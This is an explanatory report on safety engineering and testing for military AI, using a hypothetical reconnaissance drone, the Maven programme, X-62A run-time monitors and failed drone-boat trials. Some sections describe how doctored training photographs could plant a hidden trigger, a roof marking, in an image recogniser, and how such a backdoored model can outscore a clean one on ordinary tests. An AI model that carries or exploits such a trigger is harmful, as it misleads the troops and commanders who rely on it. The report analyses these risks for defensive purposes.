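In September 2023 the Defense Department issued Change 1 to the standard. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes the change's main purpose as adding civilian harm, which it defines to include civilian deaths and injuries from military operations. That makes the bus more clearly part of the engineers' job than the 2012 text did. Officials had in mind features such as aborting a weapon after launch, which help only after somebody has believed the label. Hales lists no changes to the tables of severity, probability and software control.

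A full successor, MIL-STD-882F, has been under discussion for years. A joint working group looked at 31 non-government standards as possible replacements, found only one worth a full evaluation and rejected it, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. By October 2024, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), the group had found 62 gaps in the existing standard, but a new edition still needed approval from the Defense Standardization Council. GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), still lists Change 1 as the current version, and the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement dated 1 May 2026, still refers to 882E. Programmes currently have to fit learned models into tables designed for hand-written code, and the Department of Defense's undated web page *System Safety Engineering* acknowledges that the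 discipline has to develop further to deal with AI.

### Software control and the analyst's time

*MIL-STD-882E* acknowledges that engineers can seldom estimate how often a single software function will fail, and that they have no historical data to base an estimate on. Instead of using probability, they therefore grade software by the severity of the possible mishap and by how much control the software has over the outcome. Together these give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the "level of rigour", the minimum analysis and testing that the software needs.

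The table shows how engineers might grade the drone's model in four hypothetical uses. The model file and the catastrophic severity rating are the same in all four.

| Use of the labels | Time to check a label | Control category | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use them to choose which roads to film again | Hours | 4, influential | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing |
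| An analyst checks them, while scouts and radar report independently | Ten minutes | 3, redundant fault tolerant | 2 | The same, plus analysis of the design |
| A strike goes ahead unless the analyst stops it | Twenty seconds | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same, plus analysis of the code |
| An armed drone attacks on the label alone | None | 1, autonomous | 1 | No further work |

In category 5, software has no effect on safety and needs no safety analysis.

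Suppose the analyst needs 40 seconds to check a launcher label properly, and her checks catch 95 of every 100 false labels. When she has ten minutes for each label, five of every 100 false labels reach the commander. During a fast advance, a new label appears every 20 seconds, so she can check only half of them. Of every 100 false labels, she checks 50 and misses two or three, and the 50 she doesn't check all get through. The commander now receives 52 or 53 of every 100 false labels, about ten times as many as before, even though the software and the model's error rate have not changed.

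A busier battle can therefore move software into a more demanding category without anyone noticing. Programmes tend to order new safety work when engineers release a new version, and in this case there is none. The standard tells programme offices to watch for changes in missions and users after fielding, but someone has to recognise that a shorter deadline is such a change.

The scale also stops rising too early. The index stays at 1 when a twenty-second window for a human veto is removed and no human check remains, so the standard requires no additional work for that change. Directive 3000.09 would require senior review at that point, but that review can't replace engineering work.

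A bigger difficulty is that a learned model's behaviour comes from its training data, so a reviewer could read every line of the drone's recognition program and learn nothing about roof markings. The standard counts computer data as part of software, so it covers the numbers that training produced, but it has no specific task for examining training data. A programme that follows the table exactly could assign its best people to reviewing the code and hardly look at the training photographs.

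A programme can also leave the tasks for index 1 incomplete, but it then has to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager decides whether to pay for the tasks or to prepare a formal request for someone to accept the high risk. This at least identifies who is responsible for the decision, although accepting the risk is easier than doing the analysis.

### Causes that separate lists miss

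Threats do not fit the probability column, so they usually go on a different list in a different office. Kapusta and colleagues give an example in which security testers check a robot's software for familiar flaws but never try feeding its AI model a slightly altered image. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable without considering that such an image could make the robot swerve into someone. Each office approves the robot by its own criteria. They also use different terms, because safety engineers write about hazards and mishaps while security specialists write about vulnerabilities and exploits. The example is only an illustration, but it is consistent with the division between headquarters offices that inspectors found at the Pentagon.

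One way to join the lists is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw the people and machines as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. For each instruction they ask how harm could follow if a controller

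- fails to give it,
- gives it when it is wrong,
- gives it too early, too late or out of order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Finally, they look for scenarios that could lead to each harmful case. Leveson and William Young, a US Air Force officer, developed a security variant, STPA-Sec, in which those scenarios include people who want the harm to happen.

In the invented example, the loss is that the battalion drives into missile range. The harmful case is a missing report, in which the analyst does not mention a launcher because the model labelled it a civilian vehicle and she has no reason to recheck civilian labels. The model mislabelled it because some training photographs show launchers with a certain roof marking under the label "civilian". The hazard analysts trace this back to the contractor's decision to buy photographs from a reseller without any information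 about who took or labelled them. A careless worker at the reseller could have mislabelled the photographs, or an enemy could have paid a worker to do it.

Separate safety and security lists would probably miss this. The safety list might include missed launchers, with too few photographs as the cause and buying more as the remedy. If the contractor went back to the same reseller, that remedy would bring in more doctored images. The security list might include an intruder altering training data, with restricted server access as the remedy, but that would not stop doctored photographs that arrived through an ordinary purchase. If a missile then hit the column, an inquiry with only the safety list might find a rare labelling error, order retraining and close the case as an accident.

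Ordinary testing may not help either. Suppose the contractor has 30,000 photographs, of which 150 are doctored, and sets aside 3,000 at random as a test set. About 15 of these will be doctored and still have their false labels. A model that has learned the enemy's rule will give those same labels, so its answers will be marked correct. If it is right on 98 per cent of the clean photographs, it scores 98.0 per cent overall. An equally good but uncorrupted model would be marked wrong on the 15 and score 97.5 per cent. A contractor who chose the model with the higher score would therefore choose the corrupted one.

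Tracing the cause leads to requirements that serve both jobs. The contractor must record the origin of every photograph, and the army's own camera crew must supply the test set. The analyst must also recheck a random one in every 20 civilian labels. With 1,000 vehicles a month, she would make at most 50 extra checks, which take about 33 minutes. If the enemy painted the roofs of all 20 launchers that pass in a month, she would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming that she recognises every launcher she checks. The same routine is almost useless against chance errors, because with 0.4 missed launchers a month she would find one about every four years.

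STPA does not prove that the analysts have found every scenario. Its results depend heavily on who takes part, and a team with nobody who understands training data would probably look no further than the tired analyst. Published comparisons often report that STPA finds causes older methods miss, but many of these comparisons come from its supporters. It also produces long lists of scenarios without probabilities, so a programme still has to decide which ones to spend money on.

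### The European Defence Agency's risk list

The risk annex to *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), by the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, brings safety and security together more simply, by putting both kinds of risk in one list. The list follows a system through design, development and deployment, and ends with "sociotechnical" risks such as the loss of human skills. Each of its 18 worked entries gives the damage, the qualities to measure and the remedies, drawn from a common set of 16.

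The common set of remedies is the most useful feature. For example, monitoring the model in service is listed as a remedy both for gradual changes in the data and for attacks that disguise an input, so a programme could pay for one monitoring system and count it against both risks. The entry on lost skills also matters for the drone, because the analyst is one of its main safeguards. If she gets used to accepting the model's labels, she may catch fewer errors every year while the safety paperwork still lists her original score. The working group proposes continuous training, both with the system and without it.

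The annex has no scale for severity or probability, so engineers can use it to recall risks but not to rank them. It also has little on how one risk leads to another. The entries on poisoned training data and unrepresentative data describe nearly the same damage, wrong predictions in the field, but are not cross-referenced, so an investigator who started from the damage would have to connect them herself. The measures for poisoning are reliability and explainability, and the doctored test set above shows how a measure of reliability can mislead. The remedy, checking where the data came from, seems right. An STPA team's main weakness is forgetting things, so a programme could sensibly use the list as a prompt.

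### Claims, arguments and evidence

After the analysis, an assurance case has to show that the system meets the requirements. It consists of a claim about the system, evidence for the claim and an argument that explains why the evidence supports it. Engineers often leave out the argument. A trial report may show that the model found 98 of 100 launchers, but this supports a claim about how the model will perform on the battalion's road only if someone explains how the trial conditions resembled those on the road.

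Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office, the MITRE Corporation and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, propose one top claim for every defence AI system. In substance, it is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risks. Programmes break this down into smaller claims in three phases:

- **Prepare.** The developers describe the need, the system and foreseeable misuse. They write the claims and settle in advance what evidence will count and who will judge it.
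- **Establish.** They test, fix what they find and test again, adding to the case each time, until the people named in the plan accept it.
- **Maintain.** They monitor the system, control its versions and reassess it at intervals and after major changes, including retraining.

Settling the evidence in advance is probably the most valuable part, because it stops a team from choosing its pass criteria after seeing the results. The framework also lets a programme reuse its existing safety and cybersecurity documents as evidence, so developers need not repeat a test for each office. Kapusta and colleagues reasonably expect this clarity to speed up fielding, but they report no trial of the framework and acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply it. They also set no level of acceptable risk. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence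 in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, so the choice of stakeholders is very important.

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues published in 2021, supplies some of the missing detail for learned models. It takes safety requirements for the whole system as its starting point and has six stages:

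1. Define the model's role in the system and the safety requirements that fall to it.
2. Turn those into requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Set requirements for the data (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) and show that the data meet them.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made in training.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not seen.
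6. Integrate it into the system and check that it still meets the requirements there.

Each stage comes with a template for its part of the argument. For the drone, "the model must not cause the battalion to drive into range" might become "the model must find at least 95 of 100 launchers at up to 800 metres in daylight". The data requirement might then be at least 500 photographs of launchers for each type of road surface. Stage 3 has engineers examine the training data, a step the American standard lacks. But AMLAS concentrates on safety, and a doctored data set could look relevant, complete and balanced, so a programme that uses AMLAS still needs to add the threats from a joint analysis.

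### A short case for the drone

British projects already need safety cases under JSP 936. Real safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, but a made-up example for the drone could fit in a table.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In its stated use, the drone warns of launchers without unacceptable risk to troops or civilians | Claims 2 to 5 cover every hazard that the joint analysis found | The hazard record and the STPA scenarios | The team had no specialist in camouflage |
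| 2. The model misses at most 5 launchers in 100 | The trial matched the stated roads, light and weather | An army trial, in which it missed 2 in 100 | It missed 11 in 100 near dusk |
| 3. The analyst rejects at least 95 of 100 false launcher labels | She has 40 seconds for each label | Simulator sessions with six analysts | She rejects fewer than half when labels arrive every 20 seconds |
| 4. Nobody has tampered with the training photographs, the trial data or the model | Every photograph has a known origin, and the file on the drone matches the one in the trial | Camera and purchase records; a digital fingerprint of the model, checked at each start | A third of the training photographs came from a reseller without records |
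| 5. The battalion keeps to the stated use | The ground station enforces some limits and orders cover the rest | Flight logs and training records | Two flights in the last exercise continued after dark |

Claim 2, which is about safety, depends on claim 4, which is about security. If someone has planted a response to a roof marking in the model, the trial still shows how the model treats ordinary launchers, but not how it treats launchers with that marking.

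Because claim 2 depends on claim 4, doubt about claim 4 lowers confidence in claim 2. Suppose that reviewers are 95 per cent confident in claim 2 provided that claim 4 holds, and 80 per cent confident in claim 4. They can then justify only 76 per cent confidence in claim 2 (0.95 × 0.80). A flawless trial would raise this to 80 per cent at most. Better records that raised confidence in claim 4 to 95 per cent would raise it to about 90 per cent, with no further flying. These figures are judgements, but they suggest that the programme should spend its next month on the photographs rather than on more trials.

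As it stands, the case fails. Claim 4 is that every photograph has a known origin, but the last column shows that a third do not. The contractor could retrain the model without those photographs and repeat the trial, or the programme could tell a senior official about the gap and ask them to accept the risk. The programme could avoid the weakness at dusk more cheaply by changing the stated use so that flights end an hour before sunset. The test statisticians should judge how many launchers a trial needs before "2 in 100" is a reliable estimate.

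### The Nimrod objection

Critics of assurance cases can cite the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. It caught fire soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review*, the 2009 report of a government inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger of fire and prevented the loss.

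BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared most of the case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team had completed it. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years, and so treated the case as a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. Many of his criticisms applied to military safety cases in general, which he thought were too long, too obscure and too often written to confirm what everyone already believed.

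Leveson argues more generally that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. If she is right, the Nimrod case failed partly because of the task its writers were given, and better writers would have been inclined to do the same. AI programmes seem at least as exposed. They have no 30-year record to rely on, but they have impressive demonstrations, tight deadlines and stakeholders who want the product. The framework of Kapusta and colleagues treats a system as assured if its stakeholders are confident in it, as the Nimrod's were.

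Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", to remind authors what they were looking for. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system. Independent challenge is the usual additional remedy. The practices in *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* include red teams that question a system's design assumptions as well as attacking the finished product. For the drone, such a team might ask what evidence there is that the analyst has 40 seconds.

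The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do the job properly. Formal independence is therefore not enough. A reviewer also needs time to read the evidence, access to the data and the power to withhold approval, and should lose nothing by using that power. The cuts to American operational testing make it harder to give reviewers the time they need.

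Another reply is to make authors record the evidence against each claim, as in the last column of the drone's table. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call a doubt that could overturn a claim a "defeater", and want authors to look for defeaters and either answer them or admit that they remain. Dstl also demands evidence for and against each claim, and by its reasoning an empty column would be a warning. Authors can still fill the column with harmless doubts. An enemy would also like to steal an honest list of weaknesses, so the case itself needs protection.

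There is little direct evidence that either remedy prevents accidents, because serious accidents are rare and programmes with and without good cases differ in many other ways. A programme can, however, test how well its reviewers find errors by planting some in a copy of the case. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find six of them along with nine genuine errors that nobody knew about. If the genuine errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60 per cent of those too, so there were about 15 and about six remain. If the reviewers find only one of the ten, their approval is very weak evidence that the case is sound.

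## Testing performance and safe behaviour

The assurance case for the hypothetical drone relies on an army trial in which the model missed 2 in every 100 launchers. Whether this supports the claim that it misses at most 5 in 100 depends on how many launchers the testers used and on the roads and lighting conditions they chose.

The main American guidance on such choices is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). It covers systems that act physically in the world and excludes decision aids for people. It would therefore apply to a self-flying drone that carries an image recogniser, but not to the same recogniser running on recorded video at a headquarters, where it could mislead a commander just as badly.

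### Six stages of testing

Testers can run a million simulated flights but perhaps only fifty real ones, and the real ones are more convincing. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends alternating between the two kinds of test. Testers use simulations to look for weaknesses across a huge number of situations, and a few realistic trials to check whether the simulated results hold. The table gives the usual order for a first pass, but testers can return to an earlier stage if a result surprises them.

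| Stage | What testers do with the drone | What this can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data checks | Inspect the photographs and their labels | Gaps, duplicates and wrong labels | What the model will learn from them |
| Model tests | Run the model on photographs it has not seen | Error rates for each type of vehicle | Performance in conditions that the photographs lack |
| Simulation | Fly a virtual drone over virtual roads | Weak spots among thousands of combinations of light, weather and traffic | Problems that the simulation leaves out |
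| Hardware in the loop | Connect the drone's real computer to the simulation | Delays, overheating and software crashes | The effect of real dust, glare and vibration |
| Live trials | Fly the drone over real vehicles | Whether the earlier results hold outdoors | Rare failures |
| Operational tests | Give it to an ordinary battalion with a mission and an opposing force | Whether the troops do their job better with it | Results in another region or against new enemy tactics |

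Checking the data early can prevent a misleadingly high test score. Suppose the contractor's camera takes ten pictures of each passing vehicle, and the contractor sets aside a random tenth of the pictures for testing. Nearly every test picture then closely resembles a training picture, so a model could score well by remembering individual vehicles. Setting aside all the pictures from whole flights avoids most of this problem. The labels also need checking. If two people label 500 pictures separately and disagree on 15 (3 per cent), at least one of them is wrong about each of those 15. With labels that uncertain, a measured error rate of 2 per cent isn't very reliable.

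A single accuracy figure can hide the failure that matters most. Of the 1,000 vehicles that the drone films each month, 20 are launchers, so a model that never reported a launcher would be correct 98 per cent of the time. A better model might find 19 of the 20 and wrongly label 1 per cent of the other vehicles as launchers. The analyst would then see about 29 launcher labels a month, about ten of them false. In a test with equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, only about one in a hundred of the same model's launcher labels would be false, so testers have to report the mix of vehicles along with the score.

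A system can also score well by relying on the wrong cue, such as the sand under the launchers. Simulation helps expose this problem because engineers can change the ground and keep everything else the same. The Department of Defense also recommends using software to vary the weather, terrain and sensor noise, or to search for conditions where a small change produces a large change in behaviour. Testers can then test real vehicles under those conditions.

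The reliability of simulated results depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real world. Suppose a simulation predicts that the drone will miss between 2 and 4 per cent of launchers on any flight, but on real flights it misses between 0 and 12 per cent. Both averages might be 3 per cent, but the simulation has left out whatever makes some flights go badly. The guidebook therefore recommends comparing the spread of results as well as the mean. It also favours government-owned simulators, because the developer has an interest in the outcome. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study of defence AI testing by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends giving testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools instead of having each project build its own. That would save money, but an error in a shared simulator would affect every project that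 used it.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests can show whether a model runs fast enough on the computer it will use in the field. A model might take 40 milliseconds to examine a picture on the developer's workstation but 400 on a drone's small computer. If a vehicle stays in view for two seconds, the model could then examine only five pictures of it instead of the fifty the developer expected. Engineers may compress the model to speed it up, but compression slightly changes its behaviour, so they need to repeat some of the model tests. The guidebook uses "HITL" to mean "human in the loop" and "bench testing" to mean checking whether decisions come fast enough. A contract that promises "HITL testing" should therefore specify whether it means hardware or human in the loop.

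Live trials put people and equipment at risk, so hazards have to be analysed first. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case study of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network, a type of learned model. The aircraft had completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews. Before it flew, a team applied STPA, the hazard analysis method that looks for harmful instructions. The team found 50 further safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre meant to return control safely from the software to a person might be unsafe.

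Operational tests include the effects of tired analysts, bad radio links and the battalion's own habits. DOT&E oversees many of these tests for the Pentagon, with far fewer staff than it had before the 2025 cuts. For the drone, the most useful measure is probably the share of launchers that the battalion learns about in time to stop. This share could be low even if the recogniser does well, because a correct label does not help the commander if it arrives late. CNAS similarly notes that technical scores may not correspond to performance in operations, and recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and users.

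### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose that testers want to show that a system fails in fewer than 1 per cent of trials, and that they see no failures at all. Let *p* be the probability of failure in one trial. The probability of success is then 1 − *p*, and if the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want a run of successes that would be unlikely, with a probability of 5 per cent or less, if the failure rate were as high as *p*:

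(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 this is 2.9957 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the testers need 299 trials. For *p* = 0.001 they need 2,995. Dividing three by the failure rate gives a useful approximation.

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test. A system that fails in exactly 1 per cent of trials would complete 299 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. The probability that this particular system is good enough also depends on what the testers knew about it beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 per cent.

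The test also rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would fail at least once in 78 per cent of such tests. Testers can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits some failures. Supporting the same claim takes 473 trials with one failure and 628 with two. Testers should choose the length in advance, because continuing until the figures look good makes it more likely that a system that fails too often will pass.

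If the army trial used exactly 100 launchers and the model missed two, the same reasoning rules out only miss rates above about 6.2 per cent. That doesn't support a claim of "at most 5 in 100". Four misses in 200 would support it, although the observed miss rate is the same.

All these figures assume the trials are independent. Suppose the army films 300 launchers on ten flights, 30 on each. Launchers on the same flight share the same haze and camera settings, so their results tend to be right or wrong together. If the correlation between them is 0.2, a standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 44 independent trials. No misses in 44 trials would show only that the miss rate is below about 6.6 per cent. Filming more launchers on the same flights would help very little, so the testers should fly on more days.

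### What a change of terrain does to the result

The formula also holds only if the trials come from the same mix of conditions as the intended use. In another invented case, the drone misses 0.2 per cent of launchers in open country and 20 per cent in forest. The army films 299 launchers in open country, and the drone's model has a 55 per cent chance of finding every one. If it does, the testers can correctly report, for open country only, that the miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The battalion then moves into forest, where the drone passes 20 launchers a month and misses about four.

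Models used in Maven, the American programme that uses AI to find objects in drone and satellite images, have performed worse when conditions changed. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust. In Ukraine, the models also performed poorly with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

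Testing every combination of conditions would be impractical. Three road surfaces, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 36 combinations, and 299 launchers in each would come to 10,764. Real systems have many more factors, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could have billions or trillions of possible combinations. Statisticians reduce the number of trials by varying several factors at once and estimating the effect of each. This works if dusk, for example, reduces performance about as much on gravel as on asphalt. If two conditions are much worse together than either is alone, testers need extra trials of that pair, and simulation may help them find such pairs.

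### Maven and the human analysts

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from a Bloomberg story by Manson in February 2024. Analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. These figures are for tanks and do not measure Maven's accuracy on other objects. They are also more than two years old, and the programme has changed considerably since then.

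These percentages come from a news story and are hard to interpret without the number of images and the test conditions. The gap is probably real. Even if the testers had used only 100 images for each, Maven's 60 per cent would be consistent with a true rate between about 50 and 70, and the analysts' 84 per cent with one between about 76 and 90. But the percentages don't show whether Maven missed tanks or mistook other things for tanks, or whether the analysts had unlimited time. A comparison of analysts with and without Maven would be more useful to a commander, because software that is worse than a person at each image can still help if it searches thousands of images that nobody would otherwise have time to open.

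The corps did repeat its tests. In 2024 AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence specialists, quoted one of the corps's generals on a check called "1,000 decisions an hour". Every 90 days, members of the corps tested the algorithms and considered how to retool them, while staff watched analysts as the software labelled objects. If a check covered 1,000 images, it would measure a 60 per cent success rate to within about three percentage points, but it would probably overstate how well the analysts usually perform, since people tend to be more careful when watched.

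### Run-time assurance and the X-62A

Even a perfectly designed trial cannot establish very low failure rates. To show that a system fails less than once in a million flying hours, testers would need about three million hours without a failure. Run-time assurance reduces the need for such evidence by adding a simpler, trusted monitor that takes over when the AI is about to leave safe limits. Much of the safety argument then depends on the monitor.

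*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a monitor that always keeps an escape available. In outline, it works like this:

1. The AI proposes a command, such as a roll to the left.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the aircraft.
3. From there, it calculates the path of a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as a turn away from other traffic.
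4. If that path stays within the limits and ends in a safe condition, the monitor lets the command through.
5. If it does not, the monitor changes the command or starts the backup manoeuvre.
6. The monitor repeats the calculation throughout the flight and returns control to the AI when its commands are acceptable again.

An invented example shows why the monitor has to predict the aircraft's path. An aircraft is diving at 150 metres a second towards a minimum height of 1,500 metres. The backup manoeuvre slows the descent by 30 metres a second every second, so the aircraft loses 375 metres before it levels out (150² / 60). A half-second delay before the manoeuvre begins adds 75 metres. The monitor therefore has to take over at 1,950 metres. If it waited until 1,500 metres, the aircraft would fall to 1,050 metres before levelling out.

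The simulations in the 2024 paper used a detailed model of the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests control software. A neural network flew the simulated aircraft towards another, and the monitor had to avoid a collision. The method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but engineers can rely on that guarantee only as far as their equations match the real aircraft.

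The real X-62A has an older and simpler monitoring system, a set of "safety trips". According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, these date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. Engineers upgraded the aircraft in 2022 to run learned models but left the trips unchanged. On test aircraft of this kind, crossing a limit normally disconnects the experimental software and returns the aircraft to its standard controls and a safety pilot. Engineers set such limits well short of danger so that the pilot has room to recover.

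This arrangement makes it easier to change the AI between flights. A change to flight-critical software normally requires new safety work before the aircraft can fly again. If the monitor is separate and stays the same, engineers can replace the AI while keeping the main protection against its mistakes. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, reports more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes over 21 flights. The flights included mock dogfights in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other. The team also had safety pilots and began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks, so the trips were not the only safeguard.

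A later campaign on the same aircraft moved at a similar pace. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, with outside software, safety constraints and new hardware added within three months.

In September 2024 the Test Pilot School also flew a newer monitor called Guardrails, which gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A human flew the aircraft, so the flights tested the monitor but not an AI pilot. By the formula above, 14 successes rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent. This slightly understates the evidence because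 the pilot chose hard cases, but a "100% success rate" does not prove that the monitor cannot fail.

The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence about the AI when a validated monitor is on board. This is reasonable if somebody has tested the monitor thoroughly and looked for hazards in the handover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned formation flight, assumed that a safety pilot would be ready to take control at any time and that the team would simulate every scenario beforehand. It described its scope as a subset of what an operational system would need. A combat aircraft might have no safety pilot, and its opponents could create situations that nobody had simulated.

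Run-time assurance also suits some jobs much better than others. A monitor can check the invented drone's height and position against clear limits. It has no comparable way to check whether a vehicle is really a launcher, and a second recogniser used to check the first might make the same mistakes. A monitor could reject impossible labels, such as "launcher" for an object three metres long, but it would not catch a launcher labelled as a lorry of the same size.

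### The drone-boat trials of 2025

A fail-safe that stops a boat's engine can create a new hazard. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 drone boats from a ship off California, using Lattice software from the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen boats rejected their inputs and idled as a fail-safe, which left them drifting among the other vessels in the exercise. Crews worked overnight and were still towing boats to shore at nine the next morning.

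Shelby Holliday and colleagues reported this in the *Wall Street Journal* on 27 November 2025, under the headline "We Do Fail … a Lot". The numbers here come from the long quotation of that story in the blog post *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025). The shorter extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reads as if all 30 boats had failed. The reporters had seen a Navy follow-up report in which four sailors complained of safety and security violations and said that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. The sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was immediately corrected and vetted. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

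The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* quotes Anduril as replying that it does fail a lot, but that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. The company also said that the stories lacked context and had clearly come from competitors. A test programme with no failures is probably too easy, and the Navy can fix a fault found in an exercise before a war. But a total of thousands of tests doesn't show how many involved a large group of boats at sea. Dividing a dozen boats by 30 doesn't give a reliable failure rate either, because if the boats shared a faulty configuration, the Navy had in effect tested one configuration once.

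Two further accidents involved drone boats from other companies. David Jeans of Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat had stalled during a Navy test the month before, and that another hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The rival firms Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Some weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention.

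A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. Two other people told Jeans that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product, while the Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. All the sources on the causes were anonymous, so their account is less reliable than the video of the collision.

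An idle boat is safe only if the boats around it can detect that it has stopped and avoid it. Testers could check for this before anyone goes to sea by connecting several boats' computers to one simulation. CNAS wants the Pentagon to adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, which pose a different risk to human life from crewed ones. That could make trials quicker, but a test of an uncrewed vessel still put the captain of the support boat at risk.

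### General-purpose models and fluent answers

There is no single correct way to summarise a document, so testers of a large language model first have to decide what would count as a failure. For a summary of forty patrol reports, they might list ten facts it must contain, count any false statements and have two officers mark each summary separately. If the officers disagree about one summary in five, a buyer can conclude very little from a difference of two or three points between models.

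The sample-size formula still works for a narrow task with a clear definition of failure. If a model produces 299 independent summaries of patrol reports without a serious error, that supports a failure rate below 1 per cent for similar reports, but not for comparing routes or drafting orders. The model may also respond differently to the same request, so testers need to vary the reports and repeat some of the requests.

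Suppliers publish benchmark scores, which are useful for ruling out weak models. But the supplier chooses which results to publish, and some of the questions may have been in the training data. The model a force buys may also have instructions, filters and document access that differ from those of the one tested. A defence ministry could write a few hundred tasks from its own past work and keep them secret. It would have to run them on its own computers, because sending them to the supplier could expose them. CNAS recommends contract terms that make developers disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not overlook "hidden AI". A language model inside a familiar planning tool would be an example.

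Even thorough testing of the model gives little evidence of how people will use its answers. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She said the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding, although the US military maintains that commanders make the final decision. If each target took only 40 seconds to check, as a label does in the drone example, checking 1,000 targets would take about 11 hours of work and checking 5,000 would take nearly 56.

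CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from another Washington think tank, is more optimistic. It notes that people can validate the AI's labels and concludes that targeting can become faster without losing analytical rigour. That is possible if the number of people checking grows with the number of targets, or if the software saves them time on other tasks. But being able to validate labels does not mean that analysts have time to check them. A force could settle much of this disagreement by recording how long its analysts spend on each target and how often they reject one.

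Experimental evidence from a simpler task suggests that people trust AI advice too much. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries who identified aircraft with the help of advice. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to rely on it too heavily, those with none were slightly wary of it, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were not soldiers under fire, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Language models could well make the problem worse. When the drone's model labels a bus as a launcher, the analyst can see the bus, but a false sentence in a well-written summary looks just like a true one. To catch the error, she would have to go back to the patrol reports and do the work the summary was meant to avoid.

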